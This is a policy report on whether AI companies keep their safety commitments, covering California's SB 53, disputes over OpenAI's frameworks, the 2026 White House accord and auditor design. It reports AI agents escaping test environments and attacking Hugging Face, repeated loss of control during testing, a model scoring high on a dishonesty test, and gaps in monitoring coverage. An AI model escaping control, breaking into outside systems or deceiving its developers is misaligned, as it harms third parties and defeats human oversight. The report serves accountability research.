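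### When is a revision learning?

The Seoul signatories expected to revise their frameworks as they learned more, so a changed framework isn't necessarily a broken promise. One useful test comes from Anthropic's rules for its own safety goals, which it will try not to revise "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them".

Anthropic's change to its testing schedule in October 2024 is hard to judge. Its first policy required it to test its models every three months, and it once finished three days late. It then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) still lists the lapse on its website, with three others from the first year, and argues that the shorter interval led to rushed and worse tests. Outsiders could check that explanation against later reports. Anthropic admitted that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's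 full abilities, so if the longer interval helped, those reports should show the techniques in use.

The timing of a May 2025 revision is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it released the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question didn't depend much on such a theft. That may be correct, but a company that couldn't meet the original standard would have had reason to make the same change at the same time.

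Dropping the promise to pause fits Anthropic's test even less well. The company had changed its mind about what a single company can achieve while its rivals keep going. It didn't report that models were less dangerous than it had thought or that it had better safeguards. Its new view may be sound, but it came from the same competitive pressure that the promise was supposed to withstand. Grocers gave similar reasons for continuing to sell caged eggs when customers could buy them elsewhere.

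California law now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a complaint against OpenAI already invokes the law. Companies therefore have a new reason to remove promises they might not keep, which would make their frameworks more honest but less demanding.

Anthropic keeps old versions of its safety framework online, and for several updates it also provides a copy with the changes marked. The changelog describes version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post, but it lists no marked copy. To find exactly what happened to the promise to pause, a reader has to compare the two versions line by line.

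## California's AI transparency law: when a published promise can be enforced

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the companies still write its content. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a division of labour in which companies design the safety practices and government checks their claims. New York and Illinois have since followed with similar measures.

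### What SB 53 makes binding

The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Companies seldom publish how many operations they use in training, so outsiders can't always tell which companies the law covers.

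A company's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models that its own staff use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require a company to stop development if a model crosses one. It applies to catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

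| | Under a purely voluntary framework | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Following the framework | The company risks its reputation | The company risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Changing it | The company can change it at any time | The company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Reporting on a new model | The company chooses when | The company must summarise its risk assessments and their results by the day of release |
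| Describing its own compliance | General laws on deception apply | The law bans materially false or misleading statements, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith |

The law sets a deadline for reports, whereas the Seoul commitments didn't specify when a system card was due. The deadline also applies to "substantially modified" models, but each company explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial.

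A case from February 2026 shows how much can depend on that decision. Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, versus 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had done additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

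Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish basic reports on new models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalties apply only to large developers. A large developer had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2% of that revenue. A court's finding that a company had misled the public would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

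SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The public can't see either kind of report, although the office must publish anonymised yearly totals of incidents from 2027.

Employees may therefore notice a breach long before the state does. SB 53 protects staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific danger to the public. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. If an employee shows that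 the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

A contract like OpenAI's old exit agreement could not lawfully prevent such a report. But these protections don't cover talking to a journalist, which is how the shortage of chips on OpenAI's Superalignment team became public.

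### The missing risk tiers for Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May, separately from its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI states in the newer document that it is the company's framework under the California law.

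OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The company sorts models into three tiers for each risk. For loss of control, a tier 2 model can do long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and reliably evade detection in many kinds of test. At tier 3, monitoring can't rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

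OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigns a tier or has a section matching any of the framework's four risk categories.

| Risk | What OpenAI promised in May | What it published with the models | Alleged gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | An estimate of the risk, with three tiers | Ratings under the Preparedness Framework, including "Critical" for Astra | No tier |
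| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | An estimate of the risk, with three tiers | Evaluations under the Preparedness Framework | No tier |
| Harmful manipulation | An "exploratory" approach, with no tiers defined | No matching section | No tier |
| Loss of control | An estimate of the risk, with three tiers that are mostly "exploratory" | No matching section | No tier and no risk assessment |

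The serious gap is loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it, according to the Midas Project. The danger was also no longer hypothetical. In July, between the first and last of these releases, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The missing cyberattack tier is mostly a formality for Astra, because OpenAI's description of "Critical" capability closely matches tier 3. For manipulation, OpenAI had no defined tier to assign, although Forlini reports that every category has tiers from one to three.

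OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. That doesn't answer the charge, because the law requires OpenAI to follow the document it named as its legal framework.

OpenAI has a better defence in the framework's wording. It promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and warned that most of its loss-of-control tiers might change substantially. This could excuse a missing tier, but it is a weaker excuse for having no assessment. If OpenAI did assess loss of control under the framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary with each model. If it didn't, that is hard to reconcile with its statement that it currently estimates this risk. OpenAI could still argue that tests elsewhere in the system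 cards amount to an assessment. Based on the published documents, the allegation about loss of control looks strong, but no court has ruled on it.

### The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

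OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread its framework, though it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

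OpenAI published its narrower reading of the framework in the system card released with the model, when whether the release was allowed already depended on that reading. If it had amended the framework beforehand, outsiders could have judged the new rule separately from the model that benefited from it.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. This is normal for a prosecutor, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the state has rejected a complaint or is still examining it.

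### What California sued over in November

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit relies partly on broken assurances, but its central charge is that OpenAI tested dangerous models unsafely. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53 or the missing risk tiers.

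Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested models with advanced hacking abilities in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. This kind of public nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having promised anything.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI's assurances about its monitoring and secure test environments misled customers and the public. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. The allegation about assurances resembles a complaint about a broken pledge, but it concerns what OpenAI said it was already doing, which a court can compare with company records.

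The opening of the complaint doesn't explain why Bonta chose these laws, but SB 53 fits the attack poorly. Under SB 53, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework mainly covers models it has released, while the attacking agents ran on experimental ones. SB 53's penalty section also provides only for fines, but Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

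The investigation has already produced evidence that no tracker could have obtained, but even a verifier with legal powers can struggle to get records if the company resists. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

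OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General.

In August, before either the Midas Project's Astra allegation or the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company argued that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

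### The European code of practice

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act, and a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets them. Signatories write a safety framework and prepare technical documentation that EU officials can review, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary of the framework it keeps for this purpose, so the regulator can check the company against a fuller document than outsiders can see. Shortly before SB 53 became law, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies that signed the European code as complying with the state's rules. The final law accepts only federal substitutes, and only for incident reporting.

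### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because California can fine a company for breaking its framework but not for writing an undemanding one that covers the required subjects. Precise promises carry the most risk. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that, as Gallagher reads it, barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on one honesty test. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. Under SB 53 a release like that could lead to a penalty, which a company could avoid by leaving the number out of its framework. By contrast, an outside review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

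The best evidence for this effect is that two companies now keep their legal duties and their fuller promises in separate documents. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher writes that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would therefore probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, but this would reveal little about the company's safety.

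OpenAI made the same division in May, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. According to its announcement (OpenAI, 2026), the Preparedness Framework covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements." The legal document promises "appropriate" safeguards and bars the release of any model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, terms that leave OpenAI a lot of room for judgement.

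Regulation led OpenAI to write a legal framework that is worded more loosely than its voluntary one but covers more risks. It includes loss of control, which SB 53 names as a catastrophic risk, and manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't mention and which OpenAI probably added for the European code. Without the legal framework, the Midas Project would have had no promise about loss of control to check the Astra release against.

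The law also can't explain all of the recent weakening. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already found in December 2025 that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is also poor evidence against SB 53, because the promise was in its voluntary policy rather than its compliance framework. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave a different reason for the change. He wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. A strict promise can still distort the tests that trigger it, whether the penalty is a fine or lost sales.

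Dean Ball, a policy analyst Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules but objects to letting the companies write them alone.

SB 53 still partly covers a voluntary policy that a developer keeps separate from its legal framework. The law's ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says, anywhere, about how it manages catastrophic risk. California could therefore sue Anthropic for falsely claiming to have applied a safeguard from its voluntary policy. But the law's 30-day rule wouldn't require Anthropic to publish a justification for deleting that safeguard, because the rule applies only to the legal framework.

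## The 2026 Joint Commitment: auditors hired by the companies they check

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to hire them when they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Donald Trump also signed the agreement, which is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Every company except xAI had made the 2023 White House commitments, which provided for outside testing of models but not for audits of the companies' controls. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

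The companies were under pressure to promise something. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In a September poll, about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

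The accord takes up a single page, plus signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company is to have:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
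2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

In the first two layers, the company checks itself, and its safety team can be overruled even when it is right. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The auditor and the board committee are meant to catch such cases.

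### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution, which courts can enforce. But the administration announced no way to enforce the accord, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In practice, a company that breaks its promise risks its reputation, as it would with any other voluntary pledge. A company that falsely claimed to have kept its promise would risk more, because California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

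The people present disagreed about how much they had settled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. By contrast, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks.

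The administration could still act as an informal verifier, since it brought the companies together and can ask them what they have done. Trump said in September that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. But outsiders have some reason not to rely on the administration alone. MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, received some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies, according to The Straits Times. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the accord for the company. He and his wife gave MAGA Inc. $25 million.

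### Five dates that haven't arrived

The September text contained no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and the White House then published five deadlines, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What an outsider could confirm |
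|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company announces |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company or the auditor gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, if the company publishes them |
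| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only what the company announces |

As of 6 December 2026, all five dates were still in the future, so no company could yet have missed one. Only the roadmap has to be public. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes White House wording that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company that tries and fails to hold it has arguably kept its word.

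Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need standards for the auditor to check, and a board committee could review compliance before the auditor has reported anything. Stan points out that the commitment sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. All six companies could therefore meet every deadline without a completed audit.

### The five parts of the pledge

The dates fix a problem with one of the five parts a checkable pledge needs. The accord is also fairly clear about who is making the promise, though in December the White House listed SpaceX where the September reports had listed xAI. Elon Musk runs both, and xAI seems to have become part of SpaceX, so the signatory is probably the same business. The change still matters for the fourth layer, because the independent committee might now have to come from the board of SpaceX, a rocket company.

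The accord covers "frontier" models but doesn't define them, whereas SB 53 at least sets a threshold for the computing power used in training. The missing definition matters most for Nvidia, which mainly makes chips but also develops models. If none of its models counts as frontier, its signature may add little. The accord does apply during training as well as deployment, so unlike most of the 2023 commitments, it covers models that a company has not yet released.

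The weakest part of the commitment is the test the auditor applies. The auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a monitoring system to read 1% of what its AI agents do, and the system reads that 1%, it is operating as intended even if the other 99% includes an attack on another company. The "minimum internal standards" due in January could require more, but it is unclear from the White House statement whether all six companies will share the same minimum. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards and best practices.

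Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and the companies do not promise to publish them. The companies wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology. Without a published report, the public would have to rely on the company's statement that an audit took place.

### What an auditor could see

A good audit could still reveal far more than outsiders can learn by scoring published documents. An auditor with enough access could read the logs of a company's AI agents and count how often they got out of control, without waiting for a state investigation like California's. The auditor could also examine tests of models the company never released, minutes of a meeting where it decided to release a model, or records of how it divides its chips among teams.

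Auditing also suits security measures that a company can't safely describe in detail, such as those that protect model weights. An auditor can inspect them in private and publish only a conclusion.

How much an audit covers depends on the contract. A developer could hire a firm to examine a narrow set of controls, and customers might mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives this example and adds that the same firm may have helped design the controls it is assessing. The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality.

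Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would profit from strict rules on who may carry them out. But the criticism that definitions are missing is easy to check, because the document is one page long. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they begin, use defined criteria and submit to independent reviews of their work. Few firms combine the two kinds of expertise that these assessments require. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, and professional auditors know how to test whether a company's controls and records can be trusted.

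Some proposals would give outsiders much deeper access. Amodei has called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify that the companies follow their safety practices and commitments. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. An embedded evaluator can watch decisions being made, while an auditor who visits once a year mainly sees the company's records. But evaluators who work alongside a team for months may become reluctant to criticise it.

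### Who chooses and pays: an experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own private auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Over two years they studied 473 plants and randomly chose about half for the new system. The other half carried on as before. The new system changed several things at once:

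- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Other engineers went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, which would leave roughly 6%.

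Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants in the new one. Their reports depended on who was paying and whether anyone would check, so it is unlikely that the old system had simply attracted dishonest people.

Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. They probably did so because the regulator could punish a plant severely, even by closing it, and now had readings it could believe.

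The Joint Commitment resembles the old system in Gujarat, since each AI company hires its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The experiment can't show which change would help most, because the researchers made the changes together. It also can't show how large the bias would be in AI. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but there is no agreed number for whether a company's safety controls are good enough. An AI auditor who wants to please a client would therefore rarely have to falsify anything, and could instead choose a narrow question or a generous interpretation.

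An audit can still be reliable when the audited company pays for it. Companies listed on American stock exchanges also pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors still rely on the results. But those auditors need a licence, investors can sue them, and a public board has inspected their work since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. For the Soy Moratorium, a working group that included campaigners reviewed the auditors' results. The AI accord has no comparable safeguards so far.

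### What follows a bad finding

An honest auditor with full access could still achieve little if the company ignores the report. The accord makes the board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed, but it doesn't require the company to delay a release until then or to tell anyone outside the company.

Researchers at Harvard looked into how AI companies have responded to outside findings so far. In Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

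| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Findings of a possible safety hazard, by the developers' own frameworks, in an identifiable model or company | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Findings without one | 154 |

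Companies gave no adequate public response to 86% of the significant findings. A response counted as adequate only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly linked it to the finding.

That is a demanding definition, and companies may have addressed some of the 154 findings in the 86%. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsiders who found the flaw. It may also have already known about the problem. The share of findings that companies acted on could therefore be much higher than 14%. When a company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the flaw, just as they can't tell whether an egg company that publishes no figures is keeping its pledge.

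The Belfer Center researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

The new auditors will report to a board committee with a duty to act, whereas most of these evaluators publish their findings online. Companies may respond faster to a report to the committee than to a paper on the internet. But if neither the finding nor the response is public, nobody could repeat the Belfer Center's count for the audits under the accord. Companies could avoid this by publishing, for instance, how many serious problems the auditor found and how many remained unresolved a year later.

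Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools. Bogen said these include measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix what the testers find. Without them, Bogen warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

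### A standards body for the whole industry

One organisation could test every company's models, instead of each company hiring its own auditor. In September 2026, two weeks before the accord, CNN reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. According to Rubio-Licht, the idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA.

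FINRA is a private, nonprofit organisation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. It writes rules for them, examines their business, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The industry pays for it through fees, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and must approve most of its rules. The law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join.

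For AI, the main attraction of this model is that developers would pay for their examiners without choosing them. Every developer would contribute to a common fund, like the one that paid the factories' auditors in Gujarat, and none could dismiss an examiner for an unwelcome result. A single body would also apply the same tests to every company, which would make results comparable and reduce the advantage of being careless. It could pay for technical specialists whom a government agency might struggle to recruit, and could update its tests without waiting for Congress.

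The obvious objection is that the industry would be supervising itself. The largest developers would supply most of the money and expertise, and could steer the body towards tests that they already pass or that smaller competitors can't afford. If the companies also agreed on which models to keep off the market, they could face the same accusation that brought the soy traders before Brazil's competition authority.

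A voluntary body would also lack the power that makes FINRA work, because an AI developer could leave it and go on selling its models. A broker that leaves FINRA generally loses the right to deal with the public. Congress could make membership compulsory, but Trump opposes federal AI legislation. Chinese developers would probably stay outside in any case, although Musk has proposed that American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill to find flaws and a strong reason to report them, but they might also exaggerate them to hurt a competitor. Few companies would want a rival studying an unreleased model.

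Even a compulsory body can miss a disaster if its authority is too narrow. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business they had no authority to inspect. A body that tested AI models only before release would have a similar blind spot, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in the company's internal tests.

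## How AI safety commitments could be monitored

The industry may take years to set up a standards body, and the auditors under the Joint Commitment have not started work. Outsiders can begin sooner, because they can already do part of the monitoring with methods that worked for egg and forest pledges. The table compares how people checked each group of pledges.

| Case | Who checked | Evidence | What they measured | What exposed backsliding |
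|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs | Campaign groups | Figures that companies published, and sometimes suppliers or audits | Cage-free share of eggs, and share of pledges kept | Repeated comparison of company policies |
| Amazon Soy Moratorium | A working group of traders, campaigners and government bodies | Satellite images, the farm registry and purchase audits | Soy on newly cleared land, and traders' purchases | The traders left openly |
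| Company zero-deforestation pledges | Researchers and journalists | Customs records, lists of mills and satellite images | Clearing in the places where companies buy | Comparison of successive company reports |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Researchers and journalists | Documents that companies published | Share of 30 yes-or-no questions | A watchdog noticed a missing web page |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | METR, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute | Published safety frameworks | Whether frameworks had thresholds and halting conditions, and how good they were | Comparison of old and new frameworks |
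| California's SB 53 | The Midas Project, with the Attorney General able to sue | Frameworks and system cards | Whether OpenAI followed its own framework | Comparison of the two documents, which suggested a breach |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Auditors that each company hires | Internal records, if the company opens them | Whether controls work as intended | Nothing yet, as the first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

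In four of the seven cases, people compared what a company had published at different times and found that it had backed away from a pledge. In the AI cases, there is far less evidence about what companies did than about what they wrote. A monitoring scheme therefore needs a reliable record of the promises and a suitable verifier for each kind of promise.

### A public register

Several groups already keep partial records of AI safety commitments. METR lists the companies that have published safety frameworks, the Midas Project grades companies on them, and AGORA archives the texts of commitments and laws. A single public register could combine these records, with one entry for every promise by a leading AI developer.

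Each entry in the register would quote the promise and list its date, its deadline and the companies that made it. The register's keeper would save a copy of the source document on the day the promise was made, and another each time the company changed it. Each copy would have a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the text, so readers could confirm that the archived wording was the original. Software could compare company websites with the saved copies every day and flag any deleted page or clause.

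The keeper would decide whether a promise counts when the company makes it, and would keep counting it even if the company later withdrew it. Otherwise a company could raise its fulfilment rate by withdrawing promises, as it can in some counts of egg pledges. This decision takes some judgement. Nobody can score a promise that contains no measure of success, so the keeper would list it separately and note what was missing.

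By early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had signed the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that they include commitments to create "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI. A verifier can't test that phrase, but whoever maintains the record of pledges could ask each company what it would do differently and by when, and enter any answer as a new promise with its own date.

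Some promises come due repeatedly, such as publishing a system card with every new model. Each would count as a single entry, with a line for each release. Otherwise a company could improve its rate of kept promises by releasing many minor models with perfect cards.

A promise would get a status when it fell due or when the company changed it, whichever came first.

| Status | When it applies | Example |
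|---|---|---|
| Kept on time | The company did what it promised by the due date | Microsoft's safety framework |
| Kept late | The company did it after the due date | xAI's full safety framework |
| Postponed | The company missed or moved the date but still promises to finish | Sodexo's cage-free goal in countries with little supply |
| Reworded | The company changed the text in a way that makes the promise easier to keep | OpenAI's 20% of computing power |
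| Withdrawn | The company dropped the promise | Anthropic's general promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
| Silent | The due date has passed and the company has published no result | Inflection's safety framework |
| Disputed | The company says it kept the promise, and someone with evidence disagrees | Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The label on a postponed promise would change to "kept late" once the company fulfilled the promise. A reworded promise would stay labeled "reworded" even if the company met the new version, because it never met the original.

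Companies would probably argue most about rewording, since they also revise promises for good reasons. The keeper could test each revision by asking whether the new text allows anything the old text ruled out. Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard fails this test, because the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's later addition of safety cases passes, because it only added a requirement. The label would not mean that the company had acted in bad faith, and the entry could link to the company's explanation.

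The company's own report and the verified result would appear in separate columns. A promise could count as kept if nobody had contradicted the company's report, but the verified column would stay empty until someone checked the report. Each verified result would include the verifier's name, the evidence, the date and who paid for the check.

Marking a pledge "kept" can still mislead readers if the pledge demanded little. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. The register would cover only compliance, but it could link to outside judgements of adequacy, such as the expert grades that the Future of Life Institute publishes.

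### Matching promises to verifiers

No single verifier can check everything AI companies promise. The best verifier for each promise depends on where the evidence is and how much of it the company can safely share.

| What needs checking | Verifier | Evidence | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of frameworks, system cards and reports | Outside readers | The documents and their dates | Everything |
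| Testing before release | Evaluators with access to unreleased models | Their own tests and the company's logs | A report with some redactions |
| Security of model weights and internal systems | Auditors who keep the details confidential | Inspections, access records and trial attacks | A conclusion, and how certain the auditor is |
| Share of computing power for safety | Auditors of internal records | Chip-use logs and budgets | A percentage, and how the auditor calculated it |
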